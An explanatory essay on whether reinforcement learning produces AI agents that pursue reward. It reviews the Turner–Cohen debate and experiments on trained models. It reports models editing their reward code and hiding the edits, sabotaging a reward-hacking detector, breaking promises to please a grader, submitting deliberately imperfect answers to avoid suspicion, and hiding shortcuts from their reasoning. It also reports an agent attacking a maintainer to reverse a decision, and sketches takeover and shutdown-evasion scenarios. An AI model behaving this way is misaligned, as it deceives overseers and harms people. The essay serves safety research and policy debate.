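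Cohen's essay is unfair to Turner in one respect. Cohen writes that he can find only one argument in Turner's post that contradicts his own, the claim that people don't deliberately optimize reward. He overlooks Turner's arguments that training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward and that an agent with other goals would avoid the button. The video games partly answer the first argument, because in a varied enough set of games very little except the score always accompanies reward, but Cohen doesn't answer the second.

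### Innate drives and sperm banks

Cohen thinks his critics rely on a mistaken view of people. In other posts, they had argued that the brain starts out largely random and learns its values through reinforcement. One of their reasons was that genes could hardly locate a concept such as death in a brain that hasn't yet learned it. Cohen answers that genes evidently do something similar, since people feel attracted to others before any romantic contact could have reinforced the feeling. If many human goals are innate, it isn't surprising that people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems. Cohen also suspects that some instincts guard against cheating, which would explain why people who are full find it disgusting and pointless to chew food and spit it out.

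Cohen is right that innate drives make people poor evidence about an agent that learns everything from reward. But his examples don't show how much is innate, since genes might determine only what the brain finds rewarding and leave the rest to learning. Turner's analysis of how training changes a network also doesn't depend on evidence about people.

Cohen's explanation may also apply to current AI systems. A language model learns from human writing before it receives any reward, so it starts reinforcement learning with habits and apparent values that reward didn't create. If innate drives keep people from pursuing reward at all costs, these habits might do the same for a language model, at least until extensive further training overrides them.

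Cohen has a better answer to the comparison with evolution. On Hear This Idea, he described evolution as a slow and fairly dumb optimizer that is still changing us. Sperm banks are an easy way to have many descendants, but they haven't existed long enough for evolution to make people eager to use them. A reinforcement learning algorithm can discard unsuccessful policies much faster. It can also use a learned model of the world to train on imagined situations, so it could learn a policy for using sperm banks before anyone had built one.

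This weakens what Turner says about exploration, because if a learned model predicts that pressing the button brings reward, training on imagined presses could strengthen the robot's tendency to press it even if the robot has never touched it. This doesn't refute his logical point, though, because he used evolution only to show that selection doesn't *guarantee* an agent that pursues what the process selects for.

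### Agents that plan

Some readers of Turner's post thought the question has no single answer. One wrote that if an agent plans by maximizing a reward function, we can reasonably say it aims at reward. Suppose the trash robot's model predicts a reward of 0.8 per minute for cleaning and 1 per minute for holding down the button. If the robot always chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, it will hold down the button, however much trash it has picked up in the past.

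Another reader replied that many planning agents evaluate imagined futures using a learned value function, which estimates how promising a situation is, rather than a reward function. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, looks some moves ahead and evaluates the resulting positions this way, except when the game is almost over. An AI considering whether to invent a new kind of microscope would have to do the same, because nobody could write a reward program that scores such a vague idea. An agent's estimates might eventually match the true rewards in a small world, but they might never do so in a world too big to explore. A robot that had learned to value clean rooms might then give no special value to the button.

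A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) pointed out that real systems can combine both approaches. In programs like AlphaGo, a search looks directly for moves that lead to reward, a network learns to imitate the results, and the improved network guides the next search. The commenter expected advanced AI to be built this way and thought such systems would pose most of the danger. Turner agreed with several of the commenter's points. Whether advanced AI will aim at reward thus depends partly on which kind of system developers build.

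### A dispute over novelty, and another with Bengio

Three years before Turner's post, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguished the objective used in training from the objective that a trained network pursues. The paper describes a network that behaves well during training to protect a different goal, which could not happen if the network simply adopted reward as its goal. One of the paper's authors commented that it already contained Turner's basic point. Turner answered that the paper still called reward an "objective", and that this misled people about what reward does.

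Hubinger defended the word, writing that reward functions often do have the form of objectives and that anyone with access to AIXI could use a reward function to build a reward maximizer directly. Turner replied that AIXI and other planners with a built-in objective were known exceptions and would not lead to artificial general intelligence. When asked what was new, he said he had found almost nobody else explaining how reward builds up a network's thinking. The only earlier comment he remembered was by Wei Dai, who had written to Hutter about AIXI in 2002.

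Another commenter proposed distinguishing what the training algorithm optimizes from what the resulting policy optimizes. An algorithm can search for policies with high reward and find one that optimizes something else. This distinction also came up in Turner's disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner.

At the New Orleans Alignment Workshop in December 2023, Bengio recommended the 2022 paper. In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) gave the example of an AI that is rewarded when a person types "plus one" on a keyboard. If the AI takes the keystroke itself to be the reward, he said, it might seize the keyboard and then try to keep people from finding out or stopping it. He called this "a kind of cartoon scenario" that shows how things could go wrong.

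Turner questioned Bengio about a talk that matches this one, and wrote that Bengio was incredulous that Turner disagreed. They talked afterward, and Turner sent him the post, but Bengio disagreed with that too. Another reader suggested that they were misunderstanding each other, and that Bengio meant only that training searches for policies with high reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was talking about how trained policies behave in situations unlike those in training. He added that Bengio later seemed to back down, but in a way that didn't fit the slides.

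The keyboard example is conditional, so Turner could accept it without giving up his view. He would deny that training is likely to make the condition true.

A member of Bengio's audience raised a different objection to the example. In an assistance game, a machine treats "plus one" as evidence of what the person wants, so it would be foolish to take over its only source of evidence. In reply, Bengio cited Cohen's argument that even such a machine could settle on the wrong hypothesis. The objection holds only if the machine never considers the hypothesis that its goal is the keystroke itself.

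### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen (2025) offered a way to compare these predictions in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Mallen starts from the principle that training strengthens the parts of an AI's thinking that cause behavior that leads training to strengthen them. A motivation is "fit" to the extent that it causes such behavior. To estimate fitness, Mallen draws a diagram of causes and effects, from the AI's actions through its reward to the motivation's influence on the finished system.

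Mallen's main example is an AI that writes code and gets reward for passing tests and for a good score from another model. Suppose, to simplify, that three out of 100 tasks have faulty tests, which only wrong code can pass. Developers might also run what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful.

| What the AI wants | Tasks rewarded | Likely response to the honest test |
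|---|---|---|
| To do what the developers intended | 97 | Refuses |
| Reward | 100 | Accepts |
| To keep its influence on the finished system | 100 | Refuses, to avoid correction |
| Power in the long run, for some other goal | 100 | Refuses, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrower things, such as good code and passed tests | 100 | Depends on the mixture |

Turner is right that high reward doesn't show that an AI wants reward, because three other kinds of AI do equally well. But the example also illustrates the weakness in his argument about selection, because faulty rewards put the motivation that the developers wanted at a disadvantage.

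Besides fitness, the model includes how likely each motivation was to form in the first place, which matters because training stops before the AI behaves perfectly. Mallen compares this likelihood to the prior in Bayesian reasoning, and fitness to the evidence. If the intended motivation is ten times as likely to form as a desire for reward, and training favors the desire for reward by five to one, the intended motivation is still twice as likely after training. Learning from human text might make the intended motivation more likely to form. A desire for reward has the advantage of simplicity, because a single motive covers every task, while narrow habits have the advantage of speed.

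Mallen doubts that an AI will end up with only narrow habits, for a reason that resembles Cohen's argument about video games. In an unfamiliar task, the AI may have no suitable habit but still be able to work out what would earn reward. Each time this happens, training strengthens some more general motive. But that motive could be a desire for long-term power rather than reward. And if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one habit for each might be enough.

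Under the model, training also wouldn't strengthen every kind of wireheading. If an AI edits a log of its reward, but the training algorithm uses a separate copy, the edit has no effect on training. An AI that wanted a high number in the log would become more influential only if it raised that number by earning real reward.

An honest test by developers would expose an AI that wants reward, so they could retrain it, but an AI that wants to keep its influence has a reason to hide that aim. Mallen considers AIs that want reward more controllable than those that want long-term power, but doesn't rule out that the reward-seeking AIs might overpower people.

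The behavioral selection model is least useful if an AI's motives depend on the order of events in training. For example, an AI that was penalized early for one kind of cheating might never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. This is close to Turner's account of how values form. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen wrote that the model's most important omission was the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation on its motives. The trash robot leaves the button alone only because it has reflected in this way and considered what pressing the button would turn it into.

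## What trained models have shown about pursuing reward

Neither Turner nor Cohen had an experiment that could settle their disagreement about what training produces. AI companies now train language models heavily with reinforcement learning, especially on programming tasks. A program called a grader tests the model's code and turns the result into a reward. Researchers can examine these models to see whether they aim at reward.

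*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer by its preference for reward without the task over the task without reward, so a proper test has to make the model choose between them. Most reports of misbehavior in training involve no such choice. They describe one or more of four things, each of which has a counterpart in the workshop:

- The model exploits a flaw in its grading, as when the machine sweeps the mess under a rug and the person presses the button.
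- The model reasons about the grader, as when the machine works out what the person looks at before she presses.
- The model alters the reward process, as when the machine presses the button itself or holds a photograph in front of the camera.
- The model acts to keep control of its reward against people, as when the machine locks the door so that she can't take the button back.

When a model exploits a flaw in its scoring, that is weak evidence that it aims at reward, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, and cheating can become a habit. *Physics of RL*, an essay on when reward-seeking should emerge, describes an extreme case in which a model has memorized a table of good actions for every training task and has no concept of reward. A model could even alter the reward process out of habit. Only acting against people would be direct evidence for the last step of the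 reward-button argument.

### A series of lessons in cheating, 2024

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether small kinds of cheating lead to larger ones. They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious flaws. At first the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political opinions, later by flattering a user's work, and then by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The last task, which was never used in training, let the model see and edit the code that computed its own reward.

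The model edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that hadn't been trained on the earlier tasks made no such edit in 100,000 trials, where the trained model's rate would have produced about 137. Training on those tasks therefore made tampering more likely, though it remained rare. Retraining the model not to cheat on the earlier tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

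So this model both exploited flaws and altered the reward process. Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, treats the result as support for his view, because the model almost never tampered even though its reward function was clearly broken. He gives the count as 8 in 33,000, which is close to the number of concealed edits, but the total was larger. His point still holds for the total, since the model left the code alone in more than 99.8 percent of trials.

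Someone who accepts the 2022 paper could fairly answer that the paper concerns much more capable agents, and that nobody had rewarded this model for editing its reward code. But the model made 45 such edits, so inability can't fully explain why it made none in the other trials.

### Cheating on real programming tasks, 2025

The 2024 tasks were artificial. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers chose programming tasks from Claude's real training that they knew had faulty graders. They first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

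When the researchers asked the model about its goals, in about half of its responses it reasoned about how to seem better behaved than it was. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the program in 12 percent of attempts. Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on some longer tasks it carried out as an agent.

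Three measures helped more: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The researchers call the last of these inoculation prompting. With it, the model still cheated on more than 99 percent of tasks, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, interpret the 2025 result as a sign that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. If they are right, the result supports the first step of the reward-button argument. But the effect of inoculation supports Turner. With or without inoculation, the model cheated almost every time and presumably earned about the same reward, yet its behavior elsewhere was quite different. That behavior seems to have depended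 on how the model interpreted the cheating, which reward alone didn't determine. Højmark and colleagues caution that inoculated models can still generalize in undesirable ways.

Turner argues that in nearly all the "reward hacking" seen in practice, a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A reader of his essay offered a harder case, in which an AI that had to minimize a function's running time overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. Another reader thought the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function. On that view the case doesn't contradict Turner's claim, because he is concerned with agents that pursue the reward signal. But the agent in the 2022 paper also begins by interfering with a camera, so the paper's defenders can reasonably count the timer as a small example of what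 they predicted.

A third reader proposed a view between these two positions, in which a model such as OpenAI's o3 really "wants" to solve the task and will try strange new methods that training never rewarded. It probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could. But its idea of "the task" is closer to what the grader rewards than to what people intend, so it may be dangerous for some of the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer.

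### Making models choose between the grader and people

Højmark and colleagues, at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, changed a model's beliefs about its grader to test whether the model was pursuing the grader's approval or what its developers intended.

The researchers trained a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages that presented a grader's preferences as fact. In one set, for example, the grader rewards programmers for building a list with a comprehension, a single compact expression, while users prefer a longer loop. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention these preferences.

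Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the grader gap as

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

Here *R* is how often the code has feature *f*, such as comprehensions. In the first term, the grader *G* prefers *f* and the other party *D* prefers its opposite. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second uses them 30 percent of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor.

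The documents have to describe a grader whose wishes conflict with someone else's. In early experiments, the researchers described only one party's wishes at a time, and models inferred that the others probably wanted the same thing. So a model that had learned that its grader liked comprehensions might have used them to please the user.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The training gave a second model a weaker tendency to cheat, and its gap changed much less.

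The main results come from checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different stages of training, which OpenAI had trained for capability but not yet for safety. Across 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while their choices among users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tested whether the model would break a promise, which is more serious than programming style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a forbidden tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

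| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about which party wanted which behavior roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise close to 87 percent of the time. Its honesty in the other condition apparently depended on believing that the grader was rewarding honesty. A second evaluation, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

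This is the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can move a model toward reward and away from what people want. It also addresses part of Turner's complaint that researchers can't tell why a model acted as it did, since the two copies differed only in what they had read. But the models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts, and some unnoticed difference between the documents could have favored the grader. The results also don't show how o3 behaved after safety training.

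Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Such a model might stop pleasing the grader once the grader could no longer affect it. The 2022 argument depends on a model that would keep pursuing reward even then.

### What Turner now predicts

Turner is less confident than he was in 2022. He no longer endorses his argument that an agent would develop other goals before it learned what reward was, because developers train language models on text about reward before they train them with reward. He also thinks a model might pick up the idea from that text that clever AIs always pursue reward, and then pursue it too. He expects developers could easily make a model prioritize reward if they tried.

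He still predicts that no model will spontaneously become a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result must show a model that chooses reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in diverse situations. The preference must come from standard training, without instructions or examples that encourage it, and the model must also try to influence the reward signal itself.

The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise more than 70 percent of the time in one evaluation, but it didn't try to alter its reward, so Turner's prediction stands. But his last condition is stricter than his original definition. In 2022 he would have called a model a reward optimizer if it reliably preferred reward to the task, even if it never had a chance to tamper with its reward. Someone defending Cohen could say the results are evidence that o3 meets the original definition, even if it doesn't meet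 the last condition.

Simpler experiments give similar evidence. In one, the user asks a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data shows that a grader rewards even numbers. The model answers 4. Højmark and colleagues selected this example, so it can't show how common the behavior is. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that, in a similar setting, a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training continued.

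Such experiments are hard to interpret because the model can see the hint. It might treat the hint as a better guide to what the user wants, or recognize that it is being tested. One model that Højmark and colleagues observed behaved as a well-intentioned model would have, but said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

### Reasoning that researchers can and can't see

In evaluations that Højmark and colleagues designed to detect reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned in writing about the grader before answering in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

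A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of its goals and beliefs than it seems. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" could be talking loosely about doing well, copying a phrase from writing about AI, seeking reward as a step toward some other goal, or expressing a real desire for reward. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities training, a model's reasoning about oversight could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

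A model can also cheat without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also covered a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty had partly taught the model to stop talking about shortcuts, which is why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

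In rare cases, Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading during training. Cohen's defenders would say that Google hadn't eliminated the problem even though it was watching for it. A follower of Turner would reply that occasional bad habits would produce rare cheating, while a model devoted to reward would cheat whenever it expected to succeed. The rarity favors Turner's view, unless the model usually saw no opportunity to cheat or expected Google to catch it.

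Researchers can sometimes detect reasoning that a model doesn't put into words by examining its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation had been helping it score well. This shows that reasoning about the grader affected the model's behavior, but a model could use such knowledge to do its task well without caring about reward for its own sake.

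A small experiment on a later model shows how much behavior can depend on what a model is told about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a shortcut. The model took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it.

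A model that wanted a good grade would behave this way if it expected the benchmark to reward honesty, but so would a model that took the line as a reminder of how it ought to behave. The author called the results tentative, and they came from a single environment. On the broader benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on average, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but Fable 5.2 sometimes described its own solutions falsely.

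### Models that consider how training will change them

In Turner's 2022 thought experiment, a trash-collecting robot leaves the reward button alone because it foresees that pressing the button would change what it cares about. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that a real model sometimes reasons in a similar way.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of standard tests in which the model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in the future. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments didn't mention training.

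In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an unreleased model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behavior that training could reinforce, but at other times it considered that risk and went ahead. It also asked for some of its outputs to be left out of training, or for an attempt to receive a negative reward.

That request is hard to reconcile with a model that just wants as much reward as possible. It fits Turner's account much better, because the model seems to treat reward as something that will change it and to care how it changes. A defender of the 2022 argument could answer that a model might accept a low reward now to get more later, but would have to explain how this request would lead to more reward.

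The reports give less reason to hope that Turner's view makes AI safer. GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well until training ended, and then pursue those goals. Their best guess is that the pattern grew out of reasoning about graders and reward during reinforcement learning. If they are right, a model could start out pursuing reward and later try to keep reward from changing its goals.

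### Acting against people to keep control

None of these studies shows a model trying to stop people from taking away its control of its reward. The closest cases involve concealment or sabotage. The 2024 model hid seven of its edits, but nobody was about to undo them. Højmark and colleagues cite a report on Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was trying to deceive anyone who checked, which probably protected its score, but it didn't try to prevent people from checking or from changing its reward.

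The 2025 model's sabotage came closer, since a working detector would have helped people stop reward hacking. Cohen's defenders can fairly call that a warning. Still, the researchers didn't show that the model sabotaged the detector to protect future reward, and it had begun misbehaving in many other ways at the same time. Google also looked for this kind of sabotage, and according to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behavior.

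Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to coerce a person outside the laboratory. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected the agent's code contribution, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the agent was defending a source of reward. This fits Pope's point that an agent can seek power without seeking reward.

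The lack of an example is only modest evidence against the 2022 argument, partly because the agent in that paper has a long future of reward to protect. A model training on a programming task typically gets a score at the end and then has no more reward to protect in that episode. Cohen also expected weaker agents to behave well.

A direct test would give a model control over a continuing source of simulated reward, then have a person announce that she was about to take that control back. Researchers would also need a comparison case in which she interrupted the task but left the reward alone. If the model resisted only when she threatened the reward, that would be the first good evidence of the behavior the argument predicts. Equal resistance in both cases might mean the model was defending the task.

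## From the argument to probabilities and policy

Soon after the 2022 paper appeared, Michael Cohen used it to estimate the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The Future Fund, a charitable fund, had offered a prize for essays that might change its view of the risk, and Cohen entered *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He offered to bet $500 against $250 that he would win prize money if Nick Beckstead of the fund read the paper and the essay, a bet that makes sense only for someone at least two-thirds sure of winning.

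### Cohen's 39 percent

Cohen listed the ways people might survive, gave each a probability and added them up.

| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A small group stops everyone else without using a dangerously advanced AI | 15% |
| A small group stops everyone else with a dangerously advanced AI that it has managed to build safely | 13% |
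| Almost nobody is careless, even though no one stops them | 3% |
| Every such agent that careless people build happens to violate one of the paper's assumptions | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

That leaves 39 percent for catastrophe.

The figure for laws starts from 13 conditions, each of which Cohen gave a probability between 50 and 90 percent. Most of them require a particular country to pass a suitable law. One requires that Jürgen Schmidhuber either retire in time or find that no place he wants to live allows him to work on dangerously advanced AI. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all 13 holding would be about one in a thousand. Cohen put it at 30 percent because he hoped that countries would act together, and accounting for enforcement lowers it to 20 percent.

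He gave a 35 percent chance that some group would try to stop everyone else by spying on or attacking AI developers around the world without permission from all their governments. He found it hard to name an existing organization that ambitious, and wondered how its compliance team would respond to such a plan.

The last route is hard to achieve because a single agent could be enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose ten groups each build an agent independently, and each agent has a 90 percent chance of violating at least one assumption. The chance that all ten do is only 35 percent.

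Cohen called his numbers optimistic for two reasons. He set each one higher than he believed, so that he could defend it against someone more hopeful, and he added them as if no two routes could occur together, which gives the highest possible total. If laws, a small group, general caution and failed assumptions were independent, the chance that at least one would save us would be about 50 percent, not 61. So the 39 percent chance that none would save us is a minimum only for a reader who agrees that every entry is generous and that the list is complete. The list has no entry for an agent that secures its reward and leaves people enough energy to live on, because Cohen accepted the paper's claim that no agent would do this.

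Cohen's estimate is also conditional on someone deploying artificial general intelligence by 2070, and it covers a catastrophe at any time afterward. For a reader who gives that deployment a 60 percent chance, the estimate implies only a 23 percent chance that it happens and leads to catastrophe. The risk from AI that arrives later would need a separate estimate.

### The estimate for a reader who agrees with Turner

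Alex Turner's objection, that training with rewards doesn't generally produce agents that aim at reward, affects only the last row of the table. Cohen treated it as a challenge to his first assumption, about forming hypotheses. He estimated a 10 percent chance that this assumption fails for at least one in 20 of the advanced agents that careless people would build.

The first four routes add up to 51 percent, which leaves 49 percent for a world where careless people build dangerously advanced agents. A reader who is 80 percent sure that none of those agents would aim at reward should put the risk from this argument at about 10 percent. At 95 percent, the risk is about 2.5 percent. (With Cohen's own 10 percent, this method gives 44 percent, because he subtracts the 10 where this calculation multiplies.)

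But being 80 percent sure of Turner's view means being 80 percent sure only about ordinary training. Turner excludes systems that plan directly for reward, and he expects that developers could make a model put reward first if they tried. A reader could agree with him completely and still think that one group out of ten would build such a system. That reader might also worry about agents that seek power for other reasons, which Cohen left out of his total. Cohen said that anyone who took those agents seriously might need to add to it.

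### The peer-review claim

Cohen told the prize's judges that his paper was "the only peer-reviewed argument that AI X-risk [existential risk] is likely" and that professional computer scientists had certified it as valid.

The word "likely" makes the first claim narrower than it sounds. Everitt and colleagues published a journal article on reward tampering in 2021, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter described a takeover in the introduction to their 2020 paper, but neither paper was written to show that a catastrophe was likely. The claim may well have been true in 2022, though it would be hard to prove.

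"Certified as valid" is more misleading. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false. A reviewer could agree that the six assumptions imply catastrophe without believing that real agents will satisfy them. The paper called almost all of them contestable or avoidable. The journal's reviewers also did not assess the 39 percent figure, which appears only in the essay.

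Peer review helps address a suspicion Cohen mentioned, that arguments of this kind persuade only people already in the same small community. But he also wrote that outsiders shouldn't treat his critics' blog posts as part of the literature. That is a poor reason to discount Turner's objection, especially since Cohen's reply to it had not been peer-reviewed either.

### A ban on long-term planners

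The largest entry in Cohen's table is for law, and he said he had already drafted a law that would work. He and his co-authors outlined the basic idea in The Conversation, suggesting a ban on agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people. The ban would exempt agents that plan only for the short term, agents that use little computation, and programs that operate only within a game such as chess. They also warned armed forces that a banned agent would make a bad weapon, because a weapon has to be directable as well as destructive.

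On January 25, 2023, Cohen and Michael Osborne were the first witnesses in a British parliamentary inquiry into AI governance. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), each tells a story about a dog. Osborne described a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, then began pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them. Cohen described a dog that learns tricks for treats until it finds the treat cupboard. The Paris dog was reward hacking, since people still decided when to give it steak, whereas Cohen's dog no longer needs people to get its treats. Cohen added that a bear would probably take the bag of treats by force, and told the committee that superhuman AI trained in a similar way "could kill everyone".

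Some members of Parliament were unconvinced. Stephen Metcalfe asked whether people could simply pull the plug. Cohen said that today they could, but that a much more intelligent system would avoid raising suspicion until it had copied itself to another machine. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario". Aaron Bell compared the concern to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked more closely at CERN and found nothing to worry about, but that the closer they looked at this problem, the more concerning it seemed. Not everyone in the field shared that experience. Turner had also looked closely and had become less worried about agents that pursue reward.

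Katherine Fletcher asked whether regulators could make an AI aware that it depends on electricity and maintenance, so that it would know it was "beholden to a higher master". Cohen doubted that anyone could write such a rule, and said that an advanced enough AI would start to worry about power failures anyway. By the 2022 paper's reasoning, that worry would give the agent a reason to take control of the power supply.

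Cohen advised the committee to regulate long-term planning agents that use a learned model of the world, rather than "AI", a term nobody could agree on. He said regulators wouldn't have to understand the inside of a trained network because they could inspect the design of the algorithm that produced it. Such inspection would work well if developers wrote the planner and its horizon into the code. It is harder to apply to a language model that has learned to plan during training, because the training code may not show how far ahead the model plans.

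Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said and compared the problem to nuclear weapons, which countries had managed to regulate for decades. To explain why rivals might cooperate, Cohen imagined a button on Mars that is labeled "geopolitical dominance" but actually kills everyone. If everyone understood what the button did, nobody would race to reach it. But the comparison assumes that people already agree about the danger. Cohen was still trying to bring about that agreement, and he hadn't persuaded everyone in the room that morning. Computer Weekly opened its report of the session with Osborne's more familiar warning that competition was leading technology companies to abandon safeguards.

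### The proposal in *Science*

The idea reached a much larger scientific audience on April 5, 2024, when *Science* published *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page article by Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. The article begins with the reward-button argument. If an advanced system's objective is to maximize its reward, and people at some point withhold the reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. The article then extends the warning to long-term planning agents in general, whether or not they learn from rewards.

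The extension makes the proposal less vulnerable to Turner's objection, since it also covers agents with no interest in reward, like his trash-collecting robot. But it also makes the proposal depend on the broader claim that almost any long-term goal gives an agent a motive to escape control.

Cohen and colleagues argue that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. A database summary of their article lists mandatory reporting among the proposed measures.

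The case for a ban rather than a testing requirement is that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Berkeley research center where Cohen then worked, explains that testers may have to give a system a chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. A capable system might also recognize the test and behave well. Suppose regulators think an agent is as likely to be dangerous as safe, a safe agent always passes their test, and a dangerous one passes 99 percent of the time. If the agent passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 50 percent to 49.7 percent.

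Tests of weaker systems can still be useful. The experiments on o3, for example, found a growing tendency to side with the grader in a model that had no chance to take over anything. Regulators could use such results as a warning before developers reach the level that the article would forbid. But such tests can't show that a far more capable agent is safe.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025), a published response, accepts much of the diagnosis, including that agents may behave harmlessly in tests and pursue other objectives afterward, or wait for a date by which developers will have deployed them. But Osogami proposes a different rule, based on how far agents operate on their own. A regulator can observe this more easily than an agent's capabilities or plans. Such a rule would reduce an agent's opportunities without changing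 its motives. An agent that wanted reward over many years would still plan for those years, even if it had to stop every hour for human approval.

### What Bengio took from the argument

Bengio relied on the argument more heavily over time. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), he discussed wireheading as one of several routes to disaster, alongside people deliberately building a destructive AI and an AI adopting harmful subgoals in pursuit of a harmless goal. Once an AI has learned to cheat, he wrote, continuing to receive the reward may matter more to it than any rule its makers gave it. He compared this to a corporation lobbying for laws that raise its profits without benefiting anyone else. The comparison is a good illustration of the claim that an agent can gain more by controlling a measure than by doing the job. It fits the claim about disempowering people less well, since lobbyists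 need a working government to lobby.

That year he also offered his own way to calculate the risk. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, multiplies several conditional probabilities:

$$P_A\times\bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr)\times(1-P_D).$$

$P_A$ is the chance that people can build a dangerous enough AI. $P_B$ and $P_C$ are the chances of two ways it might become harmful, and $P_D$ is the chance that existing defenses would protect us. With values of 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the result is about 18 percent. In Bengio's formula, people survive unless several things go wrong, so leaving out a route to disaster would underestimate the risk. Cohen's table would overestimate it if a route to survival were missing, because there people die unless something goes right.

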